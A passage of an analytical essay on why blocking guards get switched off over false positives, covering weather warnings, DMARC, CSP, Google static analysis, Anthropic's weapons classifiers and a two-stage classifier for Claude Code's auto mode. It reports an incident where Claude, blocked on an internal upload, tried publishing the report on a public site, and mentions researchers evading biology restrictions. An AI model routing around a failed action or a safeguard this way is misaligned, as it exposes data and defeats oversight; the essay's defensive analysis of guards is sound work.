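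R depends on whether anyone notices that the guard is off and is willing to turn it back on. If nobody ever turns it back on, every guard that produces false blocks eventually stops protecting its user, including the accurate one. In the first 220 working days after installation, the two stages would stop about 39% of dangerous actions and the filter about 2%.

### When people ignore warnings instead of removing them

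Meteorologists have a related model, in which false alarms make people less willing to act on warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) starts from the standard rule that a forecaster should warn whenever the probability of an event exceeds C / L, where C is the cost of protective action and L is the loss the event would cause.

They apply the rule to Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Answering an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each, which at $10 an hour comes to $60. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each destroys $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms could then be false. In the story, the villagers stopped coming when about two thirds of his alarms had been false.

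Roulston and Smith then drop the assumption that everyone obeys. They let k be the chance that people act on a warning, so that when the forecaster warns of an event with probability p:

expected cost = k × C + (1 − k) × p × L

In the simplest version, k equals the warning threshold w. Everyone acts if the forecaster warns only when certain, and nobody acts if the forecaster warns every day.

This calculation assumes that protective action costs almost nothing and that all forecast probabilities are equally common. Events with a forecast probability above the warning threshold w account for a share 1 − w² of all losses. People act on a share w of the warnings, so warnings prevent w × (1 − w²) of all losses. A threshold of 10% prevents about 10% of losses, while the best threshold, 1/√3 or about 58%, prevents about 38%. The Met Office in Britain used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings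 of severe weather, which looks far too high under the standard rule but would make sense if the public had little patience with false alarms.

The 58% threshold limits how far severe harm can justify a noisy guard. Under the standard rule, a larger possible loss always justifies warning at a lower probability. But with users intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold never falls below 58%, however large the loss, because warnings can't prevent harm if users ignore them.

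Under both models, it is better to give up some sensitivity, but the models describe different behaviour. In the weather model, compliance depends on the share of warnings that are false, which is 1 minus precision, so precision matters in a way it does not in the survival model. People who ignore weather warnings still receive them and may start to listen again as soon as the forecaster becomes more selective, whereas a developer who has uninstalled a guard will not find out that its author has improved it.

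Roulston and Smith also found that the benefit of warning less often can be small. When confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold saves less than 5% of the expected cost. Raising the threshold on the same forecasts avoids false alarms only by missing more events. The second stage of auto mode's classifier does much better because it examines each flagged action again instead of just raising a threshold. It cuts false blocks by a factor of 21 while giving up about a tenth of recall.

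The weakest part of the weather model is its link between false alarms and compliance, which Roulston and Smith assumed and described as poorly understood. The casualty figures in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* support a link of some kind, but later surveys of residents gave conflicting results.

### Controls that the blocked person cannot switch off

In both models, the person affected by the false alarm also decides whether to keep responding to it. The original objection rests on the same unstated assumption. It fits a developer with a hook on their own laptop well, but many security controls stay on despite a great many false alarms because the people they inconvenience can't turn them off.

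For example, visitors can't turn off HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a setting that makes browsers accept only secure connections to a site for a certain period. If the site's certificate is invalid during that time, the browser blocks the connection and doesn't let the user add an exception. The cause is often harmless, such as an owner forgetting to renew the certificate. Herley estimated that practically all certificate warnings were false positives. If that also holds for sites that use HSTS, then HSTS has extremely low precision.

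When a certificate expires on a site that uses HSTS, visitors cannot click through the browser's warning, so the site's owner loses all of them at once. This false block puts pressure on the owner, who is the one person who can renew the certificate. If visitors could click through, they would bear most of the nuisance and the owner might not hurry. A hook on a developer's laptop puts no such pressure on whoever wrote its rules when it blocks something by mistake. But sites choose whether to use HSTS, so those that often let certificates lapse may avoid it.

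Airport screening produces an even higher share of false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 passenger in 100 million carries a bomb and the equipment wrongly flags 5% of the rest. There would be five million false alarms for every real one, although precision would be much higher if forgotten pocketknives counted as correct alarms. Passengers can't switch the scanner off, and refusing the search means missing the flight. They wait in the queue, and airports or taxpayers pay for staff to search the flagged bags. Regular travellers can sometimes apply for lighter screening. In the United States, the TSA PreCheck programme offers it to those who pass a background check.

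If somebody else controls the switch, q is still above zero. It then depends on the patience of whoever runs the control, who may receive complaints from many people. If a company with 50 developers ran the noisy filter centrally, the team in charge would have to answer for 850 false blocks a day. Even if only 1 in 10,000 led the team to turn it off, the filter would last about 12 days, and all 50 developers would then lose its protection at once. Central control keeps a guard on for longer only if the team is less than a fiftieth as likely as an individual developer to remove it after each false block. Drivers' complaints to Congress ended the seat-belt interlock in this way.

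### Classifiers against weapons misuse

The best argument for tolerating low precision is that some guards protect against very severe harm. Suppose only 1 block in 10 million is right and each false block wastes three minutes. The false blocks waste 500,000 hours for every correct one. At $50 an hour, that is $25 million, which is far less than the damage a biological weapon could do.

AI developers run guards of this kind to keep their models from helping people make weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers, trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, that check both what users ask and what Anthropic's Claude models answer. Ordinary users have no setting to turn such a system off, so the survival model's q does not apply to them directly.

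Anthropic's researchers nevertheless treated false positives as an obstacle to deployment. One of the conditions Sharma and colleagues list for a practical system is a false positive rate low enough not to frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that an early prototype resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless queries and required too much computing power, so it "might not be practical to deploy".

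The improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In 2025 the researchers considered this increase compatible with deployment. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same increase, together with the computing overhead, had limited the system's viability. Their new system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long shadow deployment, in which it classified real traffic alongside the live product.

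Those two figures somewhat overstate the progress. Cunningham and colleagues also report a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their version of the older design, so the drop to 0.05% is about a third. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed much more computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues give it as a share of all production queries, so it includes any correct refusals.

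At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 20 queries a day would see a refusal about once in 100 days, compared with about once in 13 days at 0.38%. Precision could still be very low: if 1 query in 100,000 sought forbidden help with weapons and the classifier caught every one, only about 2% of its refusals would be correct. Most users would have no reason to care, because they would rarely see a refusal.

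Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes earlier classifiers that blocked only "a narrow class" of harmful information about weapons. For Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in 2026, Anthropic instead blocked almost all biology queries at launch, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months while it refined the safeguards, so launching with imprecise ones let people who did not work in biology use the model sooner.

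Anthropic also made each false block less disruptive. When the biology classifier fires, the system passes the question to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user normally still gets an answer. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports, however, that the excessive blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

Anthropic responded in August 2026 by retraining the classifier with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unsuitable for professional biology research. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a rule change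 that allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities. A developer can reduce false positives by making a classifier more accurate or by deciding that something it used to block is acceptable.

Another way to keep false positives down is to hide the guard. Anthropic said it chose invisible safeguards for Fable 5 because it could aim them more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It apologised and called this the wrong tradeoff, since users should be able to see what safeguards are in place. Hiding a guard keeps people from getting irritated with it, but also from correcting its mistakes.

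Legitimate specialists still bear much of the burden of false positives, and exemption schemes are meant for them. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it to vetted users through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. At its launch in September 2026, only a set of US organisations had access, so a biologist elsewhere who otherwise qualified would still have been blocked. For an earlier exemption from its weapons classifiers, Anthropic vetted users by hand, checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and how they protected information. These exemptions are standing overrides, but the guard's owner grants them, whereas developers using Claude Code write their own broad rules.

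Some specialists try to get around a control instead of waiting for an exemption. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek news article, recounts five cases in which Anthropic found researchers using Claude for potentially harmful work on viruses and toxins. Anthropic did not accuse them of planning weapons, but in all five cases they had tried to get around its restrictions. The virologist Kristian Andersen told *Science* that many of the experiments, if not all, were basic biology. If he is right, researchers with legitimate work responded to false blocks by trying to bypass them. Anthropic and Andersen would also calculate different precision figures from the same blocks.

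Users who can't disable a classifier can still switch to another company's model, but this weakens protection less than uninstalling a guard against accidents does. A developer who removes a hook against destructive commands still has an agent that might run one, now without that protection. A biology student who leaves Claude over a refused homework question was never going to build a weapon, and the classifier still checks everyone who stays. False blocks can therefore drive away many harmless customers while barely changing the share of dangerous requests that the classifier checks.

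Such departures could still weaken protection in two ways. Lost revenue gives the company a reason to loosen the classifier for everyone, and a would-be attacker can move to a competitor with weaker safeguards as easily as a student can. Neither Anthropic's announcements nor The Next Web gives a figure for how many users left over refusals, so it is unclear how strong the pressure to loosen the classifier has been. But Anthropic was still running the biology classifier after the August update.

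### The claim that survives

A guard can stay on without being precise. But it will probably lose much of its coverage if it often interrupts someone's legitimate work, the interruptions take up noticeable time, and that person can easily remove the guard without anyone else restoring it. Under those conditions, a guard with slightly lower recall and far fewer false blocks will usually stop more dangerous actions.

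This changes two premises of the original argument. The first, that most blocks are mistaken, becomes a claim about how many false blocks each person encounters and how much trouble each one causes. The second, that mistaken blocks lead people to remove the guard, holds only for people who can turn it off, and may be true of only an impatient minority of them.

The severity of the possible harm does not make up for frequent false positives when users can remove the guard, because a developer who has uninstalled it gets no protection. Severity matters when somebody else controls the guard, because it gives that person a reason to tolerate complaints, pay for second checks and vet people for exemptions. Anthropic had such a reason with Fable 5, and still spent several weeks reducing the false positives.

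## How to keep a blocking guard switched on

### How much error each kind of check may have

Google requires more accuracy from checks that interrupt people more. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that the company therefore allows up to 10% effective false positives for comments in code review, but none for checks that stop a build.

Part of how Google gets close to zero is by cleaning up first. Before a new Java compiler check goes live, the Error Prone team runs it over the whole codebase and generates fixes for the code it flags. A tool splits the fixes into small changes and sends each one to the team that owns the code. Only when those teams have fixed every existing case does the check become a compiler error. Engineers therefore see how the check behaves on about two billion lines of code before it can stop anyone, and nobody gets an error about something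 a colleague wrote years ago. (In the secret-scanner study, about 6% of the surveyed developers had bypassed a warning about a string that was already in the code.)

The clean-up takes many people's time, though few seem to mind. Of the developers who received such a fix and answered a survey, 57% were happy to have it, 41% were neutral and 2% objected. A bigger drawback is that the standard excludes many serious faults that no check can detect with certainty. Google reports those during code review instead, where a developer can ignore the warnings.

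In code review, Google measures annoyance by counting clicks. Sadowski and colleagues define an analyser's rate as:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

In their 2015 account, an analyser was put on probation at a rate of 10%. Above 25%, the platform team could switch it off immediately, though the team usually worked with the author to repair it instead. Under the stricter policy in the 2018 account, the team disables an analyser above 10% until its authors improve it. The team has rarely had to disable one permanently.

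This rate doesn't quite measure effective false positives, because a developer can ignore a finding without clicking anything. In the 2015 data, the platform produced about 93,000 findings a day, while reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 and "Not useful" on 48. Most of the other findings were on unchanged lines, which the review tool hides by default. Developers may have read and dismissed some of the rest, but Google could not tell how many.

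Amazon instead measures a rule by its "fix rate", which Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues describe in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*. This is the share of code reviews in which all of the rule's warnings are gone by the time the developer merges the change. The rate falls when developers ignore warnings without comment, but it also falls when they leave a real fault in place because it is hard to repair, such as weak encryption that another program also depends on.

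Developers' written comments on five of Amazon's trial rules were between 9.6% and 38% negative, so four of the five would have exceeded Google's 10% limit if it applied to comments. These shares are rough, because a language model sorted the comments with just over 80% accuracy. Luo and colleagues also cite a report by Coverity, a static analysis vendor, suggesting that developers ignore a tool once they consider more than 30% of its findings false. Both limits are rules of thumb from experience, so they give a team only a starting point.

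### When the owner switches a guard off

A check protects nobody once Google's platform team disables it or a developer uninstalls it. But when a developer clicks "Not useful", the platform files a bug report with the team that owns the analyser, which is then responsible for repairing it. The owner can also remove only the noisy part. Google has several times disabled an analyser while its author removed or revised particular sub-checks.

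In mid-2014, a bug in an analyser that looks for errors in documentation caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks, just after the analyser had come off probation. Its developer found the cause from the bug reports and click logs, and released a fix nine weeks after the bug appeared. If users had each hidden the results in their own settings, the developer might never have heard about the problem. When someone comments out a hook on a laptop, the hook's developer gets no such report, and colleagues with the same hook keep getting the same false blocks.

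When one developer switches off a guard for themselves, others may follow. Sadowski and colleagues saw developers stop using a tool after they found teammates committing new code that it flagged. Google now lets projects, but not individual developers, change which analysers run.

Under the survival model, a guard should stay off for less time if its owner is the one who removes it. But removing it also leaves everyone unprotected at once, and nine weeks would be a long gap for a control against data loss. An owner can reduce that risk by disabling one rule or turning its blocks into warnings.

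### Why many guards never leave observe-only mode

An owner who doesn't know how often a new guard will be wrong can first run it in observe-only mode, where it records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. This avoids false blocks but provides no protection. Public records for email and websites show how often owners leave a control in this mode.

The sender's address in an email is easy to forge. Two older systems help a receiving server detect forgeries: SPF, a published list of the servers that may send a domain's mail, and DKIM, a digital signature on each message. DMARC, which builds on both, lets the domain's owner publish an instruction for messages that fail. The instruction can be to refuse them ("reject"), treat them as spam ("quarantine"), or deliver them as usual ("none"). The owner can also ask for reports on failures, so "none" with reports is an observe-only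 mode.

About half of the popular domains that use DMARC still have their policy set to "none". *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found this setting on 51.4% of 398,597 sites with a DMARC record. A month later, *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) counted 458,467 domains with a record, of which 46.9% applied a stricter policy to all their mail. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days, perhaps because new domains were starting on "none".

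Not every domain stays on "none". APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) describes a scan of 280 million domains in which the share of DMARC users on "none" or its equivalent fell from 67.7% to 55.5% in a year. That scan covered far more obscure domains than the other two, so the three sets of figures don't form a single trend.

One reason to stay on "none" is that observation reveals false positives the owner can't fix. Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, questioned nine email administrators, who described two common cases. When a student forwards university mail to a private account, SPF fails because the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list of approved servers. When a mailing list adds a footer to a message, DKIM fails because the signature no longer matches. Both faults arise on servers the owner doesn't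 control. *Forward Pass* (2023) also attributes many weak policies to the fear that forwarded mail would be lost.

The domain's owner also gets little of the benefit. One administrator in Hu and colleagues' study pointed out that a domain's records mainly help other companies protect their own customers. The owner would get the complaints about lost mail.

Other domain owners never receive reports about their mail. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require DMARC records from bulk senders, but both accept a policy of "none". Berezin found 58,064 domains whose record contains only that policy, and 32,682 more whose record differs only by a semicolon. These domains are a fifth of all those with a DMARC record, and none of them asks for reports. The Internet Society found that 20.7% of the DMARC users it studied had no address for summary reports. Without reports, these owners meet the requirement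 but lack the evidence they would need to adopt a stricter policy.

Websites have a comparable control called Content Security Policy (CSP), which tells browsers which sources may supply scripts and other content, so that a browser refuses a script an attacker has inserted. A report-only version records violations without blocking them. *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) traced the use of CSP on 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018 through the Internet Archive.

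| What sites did after testing content restrictions in report-only mode | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced content restrictions | 130 | 29% |
| Enforced CSP only for other purposes | 86 | 19% |
| Never enforced any policy | 233 | 52% |

(The paper's introduction gives 251 for the last group.) Some of the 319 sites that didn't enforce content restrictions may have been right not to. If the reports showed that a policy would break the site, the test prevented an outage.

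Airbnb took more than three years to get from its first test to a lasting policy with a limited list of script sources. It began testing in November 2014 and enforced a policy the following May, but that policy trusted scripts from any source with a secure connection, which removed most of the protection. Airbnb had changed it 222 times by December 2017, and the lasting policy followed in March 2018. Each new advertisement or analytics script can cause a previously correct rule to block legitimate code, so a month of observation without false blocks doesn't guarantee that none will occur later.

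Most sites skip observation. In June 2026 Helme found CSP in force on 170,057 sites and the report-only version on 9,979. But 46.8% of the CSP policies in force allowed scripts written directly into the page, which removes much of the protection against inserted scripts. These owners kept the guard on by weakening it, which a count of active policies would not show.

Neither set of data shows whether guards last longer if their owners observe them first, because nobody randomly assigned sites to do so. Both do show that observation needs a deadline and a person who will decide what happens next, because otherwise an owner who fears losing mail can keep putting off the decision.

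One compromise is to enforce a policy on only some actions, as DMARC allows. Berezin suggests that a cautious domain owner start with "quarantine" for 25% of failing messages. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, advise against partial enforcement because an attacker can send more mail to make up for it. With 25% of failing messages quarantined, sending a third more would get the same number through. They recommend starting with "none" and reports, then moving to "reject" later.

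A coding agent that retries a blocked command could defeat random enforcement in the same way without any bad intent. A team that wants a gradual start should therefore begin by enforcing the rule on every command from a few developers.

### Two stages

An owner can observe a guard to learn how often it is wrong, but observation doesn't reduce the errors. The two-stage classifier that Anthropic described in March 2026 reduces them by examining suspicious actions twice.

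The first stage is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews the same information again, this time reasoning step by step before deciding. Only the last instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of the work of reading the session.

Applied to 1,000 actions of each kind, Anthropic's error rates for the filter alone (8.5% false positives, 6.6% misses) and for both stages (0.4% and 17%) give:

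| | Flagged by the filter | Cleared by the second stage | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 legitimate actions | 85 | 81 | 4 |
| 1,000 dangerous actions | 934 | 104 | 830 |

The second stage clears about 95% of the filter's false flags and 11% of its correct ones. It runs on only one in twelve legitimate actions, which limits delay and computing costs.

The reduction in false positives is well established for Anthropic's own staff, but the loss in recall is uncertain. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

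Rechecking the same information can't supply a missing fact. Anthropic tried to reword the instructions so that the classifier would stop misjudging what users had agreed to, but every fix it found did more harm than good. Adding information worked better. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the classifier details such as whether a repository was public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's article gives no false positive rate for the improved version, so false blocks may have increased too.

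A simple hook can use two stages without any language model. The hook against forced pushes could keep its quick text search, then work out which program each matching command would run. That would allow the log entry, the test file and the printed rule that the hook wrongly blocked. The second stage takes more effort to write and could wrongly allow a forced push made from inside a script.

### Making each false block cheap

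The remaining false blocks do less harm if the work can continue, so when Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and lets it retry. It calls in the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Each refusal message also includes an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.

Random errors rarely trigger the limit of three refusals in a row. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% would mean that three given harmless actions in a row were all blocked about once in 16 million times. With the fast filter alone, it would be about once in 1,600. Three refusals in a row therefore suggest that either the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or a rule is wrong about the whole task, and a person should look at either case.

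Google makes refusals easier to resolve by attaching a fix. Under its standard for compiler checks, each check should come with a suggested fix whenever possible. In code review, developers applied automated fixes about 3,000 times a day in early 2018.

Letting an agent look for another route is also risky. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the classifier blocked the attempt. A guard that encourages alternatives has to check each one as strictly as the original action.

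False blocks are also harder to notice when they cause little disruption. If the agent finds a clumsier way to do the job, the user may never learn that a false block was the cause, and the guard's owner gets no complaint. The owner can still find such errors by reviewing a sample of blocks, including those nobody objected to.

### Overrides that stay narrow

Some blocked work has no alternative, so people need a way to exempt it without switching off the rest of the guard. Claude Code's auto mode is designed to keep these exemptions narrow. When a user enters auto mode, it suspends standing rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as permission for every Python command, and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete, and the suspended rules return when the user switches to another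 mode.

If a guard has no narrow override, people may resort to a broad one. Auto mode's "hard denies" cover actions that it should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who needs to do this anyway can run the command by hand, which bypasses the guard for that command only. They can also leave auto mode, but if they forget to return, they lose its checks on everything else.

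An expiry date limits how long a forgotten override lasts. The altitude warnings at Guam stayed off for thirty months because nothing ended a temporary change, and in the survival model a guard protects far better when each removal is short. This evidence comes from one case and one model, and a trial could still find that people resent renewing overrides and look for a permanent alternative.

Entries in the override log don't need detailed explanations, and if writing one takes longer than uninstalling the guard, people have a reason to uninstall it. Even if a busy developer types "needed" every time, the log still records a time, a name and a command for somebody to review.

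A second check downstream makes each override less risky. At XTech, later scans found secrets that developers had pushed past the scanner. Suppose a local hook catches 90% of dangerous pushes and a server check catches 80%. If their errors are independent, together they catch 98%, and the server still catches 80% if a developer removes the hook. If both checks used the same rules, they would miss mostly the same pushes, and the second would add much less. A server check also can't stop an action that never reaches the server, such as an agent deleting files on a laptop.

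### Moving the switch out of the user's reach

A company can also make the decision for its users. Administrators of Claude Code can use managed settings to choose a default mode for the whole organisation, as Garner Health did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Administrators can also use managed settings to turn auto mode off entirely, which removes the guard. A default only decides how a session starts, so users can still switch the guard off if they are allowed to change modes.

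Server-side checks are harder to avoid. Nearly all of Google's developers use the same central build system, so they can't skip a compiler error by changing a personal setting. Microsoft similarly enforced email checks without waiting for domain owners. *Forward Pass* found that Outlook quarantined messages that failed DMARC even when the sending domain's policy was "none", though the paper also describes how attackers could use forwarding to get around such measures.

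People who can't switch a guard off may move their work to where it doesn't run. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse describe employees who care about security but find the official rules unworkable, so they devise their own substitutes without telling the security staff. The researchers recommend that organisations learn from these workarounds instead of simply trying to stop them. A developer might move a blocked task to an unapproved agent on a personal laptop, taking a few precautions that seem sufficient. The company's records would show a guard on every approved agent but omit the unapproved one.

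Locking the guard on could reduce protection overall if work moves to unguarded tools. Suppose the two-stage classifier stops 83% of dangerous actions when nobody can turn it off. If users can turn it off, and 1 in 1,000 false blocks leads them to do so for 90 working days, it would stop 77% under the survival model. The locked version would then protect the company less once more than about 7% of the agents' work moved to unguarded tools. If 1 in 100 false blocks led users to turn it off, the unlocked version would stop only 48%, and locking it would be worthwhile until about 42% of the work had moved.

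A company can more safely stop people from switching off a blocking guard if it has already made false blocks rare. It also needs a quick way for people to report false blocks, and some estimate of how much work happens outside the approved tools.

### A rollout for the forced-push hook

Suppose a team of ten developers wants to install the hook against forced pushes, now with its second step. Each developer's agent runs 200 commands per working day. The team accepts an average of one false block per developer every 20 working days, or 1 in 4,000 legitimate commands. That limit is a judgement, and it has to be strict because the hook will rarely be the only guard. Ten guards with the same limit would give each developer an average of one false block every two working days.

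The rule's author first runs it on the past month's commands and fixes the obvious mistakes. The hook then spends ten working days in observe-only mode, while the team runs about 20,000 commands. A named person reviews every command the hook would have blocked and decides whether it was a dangerous push. The author also sends forced pushes to a practice repository to check that the hook detects them, since real ones may be too rare to test its recall.

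A hook whose true false-match rate is exactly at the limit would produce five false matches on average in those ten days. The hook may start blocking if it produced at most one. A hook at the limit would have about a 4% chance of passing this test, while one with a fifth of that rate would have about a 74% chance. If the hook fails, the author repairs it and the team observes it for another ten days. After a second failure, the team redesigns the rule or drops it.

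A percentage like Google's would be a poor test here. If the hook blocked six commands in two weeks and one block was a mistake, its error rate would be 17%, but the team would have lost only a few minutes. Google can use percentages because it has thousands of clicks a day.

Two developers use the blocking version for a week before the rest of the team. Each refusal message names the rule and suggests pushing to a new branch. It also offers an override for that one command, which asks for a short reason. The server separately refuses forced pushes to the main branch, so the hook can let commands through when it crashes, as long as the crash alerts its owner.

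Every two weeks, the owner reviews a few numbers:

| Measure | What would call for action |
|---|---|
| Confirmed false blocks, whole team | 6 to 9: look for a fault. 10 or more: step back to warning |
| False blocks for any one developer in a day | 3 or more: step back to warning |
| Overrides | Any on a dangerous push: ask why |
| Machines with a running hook that passes its test | Fewer than ten: find out what happened |
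| Delay added to each command | Noticeable to users: make the hook faster |

A hook exactly at its limit would, by chance alone, produce six to nine false blocks in about a third of two-week periods, but ten or more in only about 3%. The per-developer limit catches faults that the team's total would hide, such as a rule that fails on one person's project. Somebody has to read the overridden commands, because XTech's developers also bypassed correct warnings.

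To step back, the owner changes this one rule from a block to a warning for everybody, for at most five working days. The warning shouldn't last longer, because Google's compiler engineers found that developers ignored warnings. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, moved its Content Security Policy from blocking to report-only in September 2018 and had abandoned it by the end of November. After the five days, the owner either restores the repaired rule or deletes it openly.

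A warning is enough for a forced push because the server still protects the main branch. If the rule is the only thing preventing an agent from deleting a production database, the owner should instead have a person approve each matching command until the rule is fixed.
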